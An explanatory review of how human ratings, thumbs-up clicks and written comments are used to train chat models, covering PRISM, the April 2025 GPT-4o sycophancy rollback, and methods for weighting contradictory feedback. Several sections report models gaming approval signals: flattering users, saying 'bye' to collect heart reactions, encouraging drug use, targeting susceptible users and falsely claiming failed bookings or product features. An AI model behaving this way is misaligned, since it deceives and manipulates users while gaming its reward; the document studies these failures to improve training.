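| Comments used | Change in the length weight per unit of the score | Standard error |
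|---|---|---|
| All the participant's other conversations | −6.16 | 1.54 |
| Earlier conversations only | −3.50 | 1.05 |
| The same conversation | −0.39 | 0.63 |

People who had asked for shorter answers elsewhere gave length less weight. The result for earlier conversations is the most useful, because a developer predicting someone's next rating can use only past data. A score of 0.5 on earlier comments lowers the length weight by 1.75 points, from about 5.6 to about 3.8. By this estimate, such a person still rewards longer answers, though less than others do.

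The coefficients cover requests for both longer and shorter answers. Requests for longer answers were much more common, so a good part of the association probably comes from people who asked for more detail and gave length more weight. The model assumes that the two kinds of request have equal and opposite effects, but there were too few requests for shorter answers to test this well.

Stated priorities didn't supply the same information as the comments. When the researchers put comments and relative priorities into one model, the effect of the comments hardly changed (−6.38), and the priorities added nothing detectable. This is unsurprising because the survey didn't mention length. A slider for length might have worked at least as well as the comments, but comments let participants bring up features nobody had thought to ask about.

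### Why comments didn't match the ratings beside them

These comments showed no detectable link with the weight on length, although one would expect a comment to fit best with the ratings from the same conversation. The 95% interval, about −1.6 to 0.8, rules out an effect as large as −3.50 but not a small one.

Noise explains at least part of this. Whether someone complains about length depends on what they have just read, so a single comment is weak evidence of their usual taste, and an average over five conversations is better. In a regression, noise in a predictor pulls its coefficient towards zero. If requests reflected only a stable taste, one comment should give a coefficient about a fifth to a quarter the size of the one from five comments, or roughly −1.2 to −1.5. The interval only just includes those values. The same effect would explain why earlier conversations, which are fewer,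 gave a smaller coefficient than all the other conversations.

The design of PRISM could account for the rest. Participants rated the answers to their first message, but their comments covered the whole conversation, so "too long" may refer to a later reply. The chatbot they rated highest also wrote all the later replies. A participant who preferred a long first answer would then get more long answers and have more reason to complain about length, which would weaken the expected link and might cancel it. If all four first answers were too short, a participant could reasonably ask for more detail, but that request wouldn't predict which answer they rated highest.

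PRISM also asked a different kind of question. Its participants described what an ideal conversation would have been like, whereas HelpSteer3-Preference annotators explained a particular choice. The null result is therefore not evidence that rationales fail to explain choices, though it does count against treating a general remark at the end of a chat as the reason for a rating given at the start. In PRISM, comments were better evidence about the participants than about their ratings.

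### How well people know their own reasons

PRISM also uses sliders to record participants' reasons for particular choices. Chen and colleagues found that these reasons had almost no relation to the measured features of the chosen answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect association, the association was 0.03 for the matching text measure and 0.05 for length, compared with 0.55 for the participant's own rating of the attribute. People who said they chose an answer for its creativity had usually also rated it as creative, but its wording was hardly more varied than that of the other answers.

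*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) contains the best-known argument that people have little insight into such matters. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

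Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by picking a cause that seems plausible, not by remembering how they made it. In another of their studies, students said that a passage had made an extract from a novel more moving, though readers were just as moved without it. Students who hadn't seen the passage predicted much the same effect, which suggests that both groups relied on a common theory of what moves readers. On this account, an explanation is accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Factuality is a respectable reason for preferring an answer, but few people would think to say they preferred one because it was longer.

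The evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenters wanted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study asked what caused a decision, and that people can be wrong about that and still know how they went about deciding.

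People have some insight into their own priorities. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, the weights people report typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.70 with the weights inferred from their choices. The PRISM comments are consistent with this, since people who complained about long answers rewarded length less.

A related problem affects attribute ratings. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students a video of a college teacher with a Belgian accent. Half saw him answer questions warmly and half coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Another 34 students watched the videos without sound and rated his appearance about the same in both, so the difference didn't come from how he looked.

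The students didn't notice this influence. Most denied that their liking for the teacher had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version thought instead that his looks, manner and accent had made them like him less. Similarly, an annotator who dislikes a chatbot's answer might mark down its fluency and then give poor fluency as the reason for the low overall rating.

PRISM's ratings are open to a halo effect because participants rated the seven qualities only after choosing a favourite, and only for that favourite. The chatbots' average scores for different qualities had a mean correlation of 0.92, which could reflect a halo effect or better chatbots being better at most things. A halo effect can't be the whole explanation, because when Chen and colleagues compared each reason with the ratings of all seven qualities, its association with the same quality was between 0.20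 and 0.58, and its average association with the other six was at most 0.07. But participants answered both sets of questions together, in nearly the same words, which would also produce a close match.

### Predicting the next choice

A link between comments and ratings is useful for training only if it improves predictions. Chen and colleagues hid one conversation at a time and predicted which of two answers the participant had rated higher. A model that treated everyone alike was right for 65.8% of pairs. They then added different kinds of information:

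| Addition | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comments from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| The participant's past liking for particular chatbots | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| The participant's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Feature weights from the participant's other ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Stated priorities, combined with text measures | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
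| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| A more flexible model with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Comments were the only personal information with an interval entirely above zero, but they corrected only about one prediction in 770. That result could be due to chance, because there were 12 comparisons and no adjustment for multiple comparisons. The more flexible model, which allows features to interact, corrected about one in 90. A developer with this dataset would gain more from a better model of the average person than from using anything participants said about themselves.

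This probably understates what comments could add. An independent coder read a sample of the comments, and the researchers used the coder's labels to estimate that the rules had found only 22% of the requests for shorter answers and 18% of those for longer ones. The rules missed indirect requests, such as a wish for more examples. About a quarter of the requests they found were false positives. Such errors usually weaken an association, but they can sometimes exaggerate it.

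The coder's check also covers at most a quarter of the conversations with requests for shorter answers. The 7% of participants who made such requests must account for at least 90 conversations, but only 22 of those lay outside the texts the researchers had used to develop the rules. The researchers added the analysis of comments after writing their plan and describe it as exploratory. A language model could probably classify the comments more accurately than a list of phrases, and it might also find requests about other features.

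### PRISM-X

Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited participants back to talk to models trained on the PRISM ratings, and 530 of them took part. Each person held conversations with four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, without knowing which was which:

- The generic version had no training on PRISM.
- The pooled version was trained on everyone's ratings together.
- The personalised version had the same training, plus a short learned code for each participant.
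- The prompted version received a description of the participant in words. For half of the participants this covered only demographics, and for the rest it also summarised their written preferences and past conversations.

After the first answer, participants preferred the personalised version in 31.8% of cases, the pooled version in 28.5%, the generic one in 22.0% and the prompted one in 17.7%. After a full conversation, they rated the personalised version 5.8 points above the generic one on a scale of 0 to 100, and the pooled version 4.3 points above it, so personalisation added about 1.5 points over pooling. Chen and colleagues also found small gains from using personal information in their predictions, and here the judges were the people whose preferences the model had learned.

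The prompted version's poor result is weak evidence that ratings are more useful than words. When its prompts included the summary, it earned an average rating of 59, about the same as the generic version, but when they included only demographics, it earned 52. It also wrote the shortest answers, and once the researchers adjusted for length, it was no longer significantly less likely to be a participant's first choice. None of the four versions learned from comments during training.

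Length mattered for the trained versions too. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. The two trained versions wrote about 49 characters more than the generic one, which would multiply their odds by 1.25. The actual increase was 1.31 times for the pooled version and 1.46 times for the personalised version, so length could explain most of the pooled version's advantage and about half of the personalised version's. The personalised version still had a significant lead after adjusting for length.

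Changing tastes probably do not explain the weak link between priorities and ratings. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of an ideal AI they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences, though the share of the group using chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Agreeing with an old statement is easier than writing the same one again, but fewer than half of the participants changed the text when they had the chance, and most changes were small.

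Training on ratings also changed the models in ways that had little to do with the qualities in the survey. According to GPT-5.4's scores of the conversations, the trained models agreed with users more, flattered them more and acted more like a friend. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale went with a rating 2.25 points higher. The increase for specific, tailored advice was more than twice as large. Kirk and colleagues warn that flattery may harm users over time, and a rating at the end of a short conversation comes too early to reflect that harm.

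## GPT-4o in April 2025: thumbs-up data against testers' remarks

The trained models in PRISM-X flattered people more than the generic version did. OpenAI had the same problem on a far larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised whatever they said. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Other answers were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of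 them for speaking their truth.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. The next day it began moving users back to an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives the company's fullest explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened "our primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

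OpenAI didn't explain how it turned thumbs ratings into a reward. Each rating applies to a single answer, so there is no pair of answers to compare. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the rating, and that the policy over-optimised against that model.

### How a second reward can weaken a restraint

People may click thumbs up because an answer was right or because it pleased them, and a policy trained on thumbs gains from either. Let $c$ be how correct an answer is and $f$ how flattering, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the primary reward is $c - 0.5f$, so it penalises flattery, and the thumb reward is $c + f$. If the developer adds the thumb reward with weight $w$, the total is

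$$R = (c - 0.5f) + w(c + f) = (1 + w)\,c - (0.5 - w)\,f$$

Adding thumbs-up data raises the reward for being correct, which is a good reason to use it. It also shrinks the penalty for flattery from 0.5 to $0.5 - w$, where $w$ is the weight on the thumbs-up data, even though the primary reward stays the same. The penalty disappears at $w = 0.5$, and above that flattery increases the total reward.

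Take two answers to the question about the café. The candid one has $c = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, and the flattering one has $c = 0.6$ and $f = 0.9$. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.2 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, the result is:

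| Weight on thumbs | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.10 | 2.40 | 82% |

At a weight of 0.5, the candid answer still has the higher reward, but the flattering one is almost four times as common as before. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its real weights. The example shows only that adding a new signal can unintentionally undo a restraint.

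A written comment could in principle separate the two reasons for clicking thumbs-up. But few users would write that they liked an answer because it flattered them, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers didn't mention the position of the stockings.

### Good numbers and a vague complaint

Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has expert testers talk to the model, and tries it on a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen groups. The April update generally did well in the automated evaluations, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the evaluations and the A/B test, and later called this the wrong decision.

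OpenAI's A/B results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and flattery could raise all three. If training had taught the policy to earn thumbs-ups by flattering users, the tests would have recorded that as an improvement. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. None of OpenAI's launch evaluations measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

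The testers' remarks were useful because they came from people whose approval the policy hadn't been trained to win. But by OpenAI's account, the remarks were vague. Some testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. A developer can't tell from "slightly off" what to measure or how many conversations are affected, so the remarks could serve as a warning, but someone would still have had to find out what was wrong.

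The warning may have been clearer than OpenAI's post suggests. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The article places this before the launch but gives no date. Both accounts could be true if the formal test results never included the discussion.

One launch is not enough to support the rule Lambert quotes from Jeff Bezos, that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. OpenAI didn't say in its post how often testers had found something off about updates that turned out well. If they felt that way about half of the good updates, their unease about this one would have been weak evidence of a problem.

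### Thumbs were not the only suspect

OpenAI blamed several changes in combination and published no ablation, an experiment that removes one change at a time to see which ones matter. Its engineers seem to have mainly blamed user feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at the company examined the update and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

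Other evidence suggests that the thumbs ratings were not the only cause of the sycophancy. An OpenAI model designer said that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, which included the March version that OpenAI went back to. OpenAI may also have made some use of thumbs ratings before the April update, since its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described learning from them as part of how it shapes its models.

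Memory may also have contributed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models messages designed to invite agreement, many of them containing claims the models should have challenged. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

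### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

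Most of these promises concern the decision to launch, not the reward. Testers' remarks can now stop a release, but OpenAI didn't say it would train on them. Its main promise about training, made in the first statement, was to change how it used feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. By the end of July 2025, according to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes.

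### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has published something close to the ablation that OpenAI's post lacks, for a different chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Love reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to Meta AI's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the reaction, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The versions differed only in the weight on this reward, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

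| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to one extra heart in roughly 3,600 replies. It came with replies that were more cheerful but less helpful, as measured by a separate reward model. Safety scores also fell, and the researchers found that the Love model sometimes penalised justified refusals. Reply length hardly changed, so it can't explain the extra hearts.

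For example, the policy exploited the signal by saying "bye". Users often gave hearts to friendly farewells, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight began ending conversations when users had not asked it to. In one conversation, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish.

Han and colleagues studied hearts rather than thumbs-ups, and they didn't measure sycophancy. But because the versions differed only in one weight, the result is good evidence that adding an approval signal can make a model worse on the qualities other rewards are meant to protect. Anyone judging an A/B test only by hearts would have picked the version with the most farewells. The researchers suggest using the Love reward only when helpfulness is already high, instead of adding the rewards together. In the café example,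 a rule like that could keep extra thumbs-ups from offsetting a flattering answer's lower correctness.

### When some users reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how bad the results can get. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs from simulated users, played by other language models, in four settings:

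- People who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, asked a therapy chatbot for support.
- People asked a chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed.
- People who were unsure about trying something harmful asked for advice.
- People asked political questions that revealed their own views.

Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to exploit the feedback in all four settings. For example, it encouraged drug use and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful support. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else.

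The usual safeguards worked poorly. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little, even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with GPT-4o-mini stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no change after training, so adding such tests to a launch process, as OpenAI promised, might not catch harm aimed at a few users.

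The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers. The experiment therefore shows how training on such feedback affects a model, but it doesn't measure how many real users would give that feedback.

### Approval before and after the outcome

A user can also sincerely approve of an answer and later find out that it was bad. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on preferences from a simulated customer. The customer judged one version's conversations as soon as they ended, and the other's only after learning how the purchase had turned out. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the versions and rated it before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

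| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 if the customer buys something that doesn't meet their requirement and 0 if they buy nothing. If they buy a suitable product, utility is higher the closer the price is to that of the cheapest suitable one. The immediate ratings are almost the same despite a large difference in how well the chatbots served people. In one example, a model trained on immediate judgements falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer required.

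A written comment would probably have failed here too, because a customer who believes the claim about the resolution has no reason to complain until the television arrives. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight suits this problem better than a comment box at the end of the chat.

### Written reactions from the people being persuaded

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, come closest to testing whether free-text feedback would have helped. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for a simulated audience of 20 characters. One method used only the audience's choices between two messages. The other also trained the model to predict what each character wrote about the messages.

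GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of problem, such as false claims about a product. With two models, that makes ten comparisons for each method. Problems became more common in nine of the ten after training on choices alone, and in nine after training on choices and comments. The models trained with comments had more problems than those trained only on choices in six cases, fewer in three and the same number in one. They were also slightly more persuasive on average. Most of the differences between the methods are small, but the comments clearly didn't prevent the increase in problems.

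This makes sense because the comments came from the same audience that the model was meant to win over. They could help the model learn what the audience liked, but the characters in that audience had little reason to object to a false claim they believed. OpenAI's testers instead compared GPT-4o's behaviour with the company's published principles, which include not flattering users.

Lambert quotes John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta provide some evidence on this from three datasets of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this gap came from cases where the user was right and the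 model should have agreed.

So people don't reward flattery as consistently as the GPT-4o incident might suggest. But in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, the gap rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, it was −2.3 points for the same kind of claim. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove Schulman right. It also doesn't show how a modest preference in the data becomes a strong tendency in a policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or their interaction is responsible.

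## How a learner can treat a contradictory score and comment

Scores can contradict each other as well as the comments that accompany them. People can rank two answers one way when they rate them separately and the other way when they compare them, and one person can give the same answer very different scores on different occasions. When a reader gives an answer 5 out of 5 but writes that they gave up halfway through, a developer might keep the score and ignore the comment because a number needs no interpretation, but the scores can still be inconsistent.

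### Ratings against rankings

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had two groups of 13 crowdworkers judge answers by Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. One group rated each answer separately from 1 to 7. The other compared answers in pairs, choosing the better one or calling them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements of each item and checked whether the ratings agreed with the direct comparisons. They also had GPT-3.5 judge about 42,000 pairs both ways.

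| Result | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and rankings agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, but most of these cases involved a tie. Different people gave the ratings and the rankings, so the human figures don't show people contradicting themselves. In HelpSteer2, where the same annotators rated two responses and then compared them, the comparisons followed the ratings closely.

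Much of the disagreement may be ordinary differences between people. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's rankings with those of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the ratings and rankings agree 63.1% of the time. But three people's combined judgements should be steadier than one person's, so the format probably also makes some difference.

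Some annotators' explanations of their judgements suggest what that difference might be. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, using the word "peeling". The first answer was short but had no blank. The second was a much longer story that gave away the answer. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the second, one of them because it was a riddle and the first was boring by comparison. People who rated the answers separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, mainly because the second broke so many instructions.

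The evaluation format also affects which reward model looks better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to new prompts. People then judged the picks against answers from an OpenAI model. When they compared answers directly, the ranking-trained model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When they rated answers separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. The pattern remained when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and used the same loss for both models, so a difference in loss can't be the whole cause. A developer who tests comment-trained models in only one format could be misled in the same way.

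### Two scores from the same person

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for people who contradict themselves (*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). In 683 cases, a PRISM participant had scored answers to the same or nearly the same prompt twice. The scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale in 136 of those cases (20%). In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, the gap was that large in 240 of 673 cases (36%).

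Both figures include some reasonable differences in scores. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases involved identical answers, and a person can reasonably give two different answers different scores. The PluriHarms cases come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt is more harmful than the other. On the other three, which make the same request in different words, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points.

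Some of the remaining contradictions are hard to explain. One PRISM participant said "Hello" to a chatbot three times, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Participants often saw several answers at once, so the other answers may have affected the score, but probably not by 90 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues then used their own judgement to sort 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were the same. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference, as with the greeting. In 14, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot from whatever came to mind. Four looked like carelessness or confusion, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often people repeat a score.

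The problem also occurs outside text. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) plots the feedback that 50 people gave while watching an agent play simple games, and finds that nearly identical moments received very different values.

### Four explanations for a contradiction

A reader who gives the wordy egg answer 5 out of 5 and writes "Too long, I gave up halfway through" could have done so for several reasons:

| Explanation | In the egg example | Use in training | Evidence for it |
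|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | The reader meant to click 1 | Keep the comment and correct or drop the score | The reader gives a low score when rating the answer again |
| A misread comment | The reader gave up on a long recipe, not on the answer | Keep the score and relabel the comment | Someone who can't see the score interprets the comment differently |
| Answers to different questions | The reader liked the answer overall but found it too long | Keep the score as an overall rating and the comment as an attribute rating | The reader gives both judgements again, and likes a shorter version as much or slightly more |
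| A mistaken reason | The reader complains about the length, but it made the answer look well researched | Keep the score, but don't use the comment to set weights | The reader gives a lower score to a shorter version with the same facts |

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a single judgement can't separate causes like these, and that a developer has to ask for the judgement again. Asking again catches slips, which people seldom repeat on the same item. It doesn't expose a mistaken reason, because someone can be wrong about their own reasons every time. To expose one, the developer has to shorten the answer while keeping its facts.

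Besides limited self-insight, a comment might fail to match a score because of how the quality it mentions was measured. In PRISM, stated priorities matched ratings better when Chen and colleagues measured each quality as people perceived it. Similarly, a developer who counts words to check a complaint about length could miss a real link between the complaint and the score, because repetition can make an answer feel long.

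### Weighing the score against the comment

Suppose the score and the comment are both evidence about one fact, whether the output is good or bad. Scores are right 80% of the time, and a classifier reads comments correctly 70% of the time. Half of all outputs are good, and the two kinds of error are independent. If the score is favourable and the comment unfavourable, there are two possibilities. Either the output is good and the comment misleading, or it is bad and the score wrong. Bayes' rule compares them:

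$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.12}{0.19} \approx 0.63$$

The output is probably good, but the learner should be much less sure than the 80% it would have had from the score alone. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Chance that the output is good |
|---|---|
| As above | 63% |
| Comments read correctly 80% of the time | 50% |
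| Comments read correctly 90% of the time | 31% |
| 80% of outputs good, comments read correctly 70% of the time | 87% |

Always trusting the score, or always trusting the comment, therefore can't suit every dataset. A better classifier or a change in how often the policy writes good answers can reverse which one the learner should trust.

Assuming that score and comment errors are independent is a strong assumption too. With these error rates, it implies that the score and comment would disagree for 38% of outputs, which is more than researchers found in any of the review datasets. Part of the reason may be that the errors are correlated, since a reader who wrongly believes a fact is false will mark the answer down and also complain about it. If both are wrong for 12% of outputs instead of 6%, with the same overall error rates, contradictions fall to 26% of outputs, and an output with a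 favourable score and an unfavourable comment has a 69% chance of being good.

None of this arithmetic applies if the score is about the whole answer and the comment is about one fault, because both can then be right. The pair instead contains information about the reader's weights. Take the earlier model, in which a rating is a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity, each scored from 0 to 4. The reader gives the answer a 4, the top rating on this scale. If the answer's accuracy is 4 and the complaint about length means that its brevity is 1, then with a weight of $w$ on accuracy,

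$$4w + 1(1 - w) = 1 + 3w \ge 3.5$$

so $w$ is at least 0.83, and the weight on brevity is at most 0.17. A learner that treated this pair as a conflict would lower the reward of an answer the reader liked. A learner that trusted only the comment would push the policy towards brevity, which this reader hardly cares about. The inference could still be wrong for a generous reader who gives nearly everything a 4, so the developer should compare several answers rated by the same person.

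### Dropping the item

The simplest treatment is to delete every item whose score and comment contradict each other. If all the contradictions are mistakes, this loses little information. In the 63% example, a contradictory score and comment together provide only 0.05 bits about whether the output is good, compared with 0.54 bits when both are favourable.

Deleting contradictory items loses more useful information if some of them express mixed opinions, because those items help to reveal the weights. Deletion can also remove some people's judgements more than others'. In the reviews of tourist attractions, for instance, deleting mismatches would remove more of the experienced reviewers' judgements than of anyone else's.

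Deleting items that several people disagree on, as NVIDIA's researchers did for HelpSteer2, has a similar effect on minority tastes. Suppose 70% of people prefer a detailed answer and 30% a short one, and three people picked at random judge each pair. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, 37% of the data remains, and the detailed answer wins in 93% of those pairs. A reward model trained on them would learn that almost everyone prefers detail.

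Removing annotators instead of items also has risks. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out the least consistent annotators in PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. They weren't necessarily better judges, because someone who rates most prompts close to 100 has little room for a 15-point gap. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that demographics, ideology and personality hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't use these traits to screen annotators in advance.

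### Giving doubtful items less weight

A developer can also keep a doubtful item but reduce its influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this for annotators who disagree with each other. Their algorithm doesn't use comments, but its steps show what a version for scores and comments would need:

1. Reduce each annotator's judgement of a pair to "A is better", "B is better" or a tie.
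2. Guess the true preference for each pair, and use the guesses to estimate how often each annotator gives each label when A is really better, when B is, and when neither is.
3. Use these estimates to improve the guesses, and repeat until both settle. (Statisticians call this expectation–maximisation.)
4. Drop the pairs whose most probable true label is a tie.
5. Multiply each remaining pair's loss by a weight that depends on how far the reliable annotators agree.

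The guesses in the third step come from a longer version of the Bayes calculation above:

$$P(T_i = t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

Here $T_i$ is the true preference for pair $i$, and $\pi_t$ is how common the true label $t$ is. $C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ gives the label $y_{ij}$ when the true label is $t$. An annotator's reliability is their average chance of giving the right label across the three cases.

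For the weight, the algorithm leaves out tie votes and adds up the reliability behind each answer. It then computes the entropy $H$ of the two shares, which is 0 bits if everyone agrees and 1 bit for an even split. The weight is

$$\tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(1 - H) + 1\big)$$

| Votes from four annotators | Weight |
|---|---|
| Four for A | 0.88 |
| Three for A, one much less reliable for B (0.4 against 0.7) | 0.68 |
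| Three for A, one equally reliable for B | 0.59 |
| Two for each | 0.50 |

By this formula, even an evenly split pair keeps more than half the weight of a unanimous one, so the weights are gentle. The bigger change is in the number of pairs the algorithm drops. The share that counted as ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2, compared with treating all annotators alike. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref by direct preference optimization fit this. The scores are win rates, with AlpacaEval 2 corrected for length:

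| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators treated alike | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Annotators' own low-confidence judgements removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weights, without the estimated preferences | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated preferences, without the weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the estimated preferences. Asking annotators how confident they were gave about half of the gain on Arena-Hard without an algorithm, though differences of a point or two on 500 prompts could be due to chance.

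Across two datasets, two base models and three training methods, the full algorithm raised 32 of 36 scores and lowered four slightly. The largest gains came on HelpSteer2 with SimPO, which had performed very badly without the algorithm. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each judgement's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator's identity. The gains on that dataset are therefore weak evidence that the algorithm can distinguish reliable annotators from unreliable ones.

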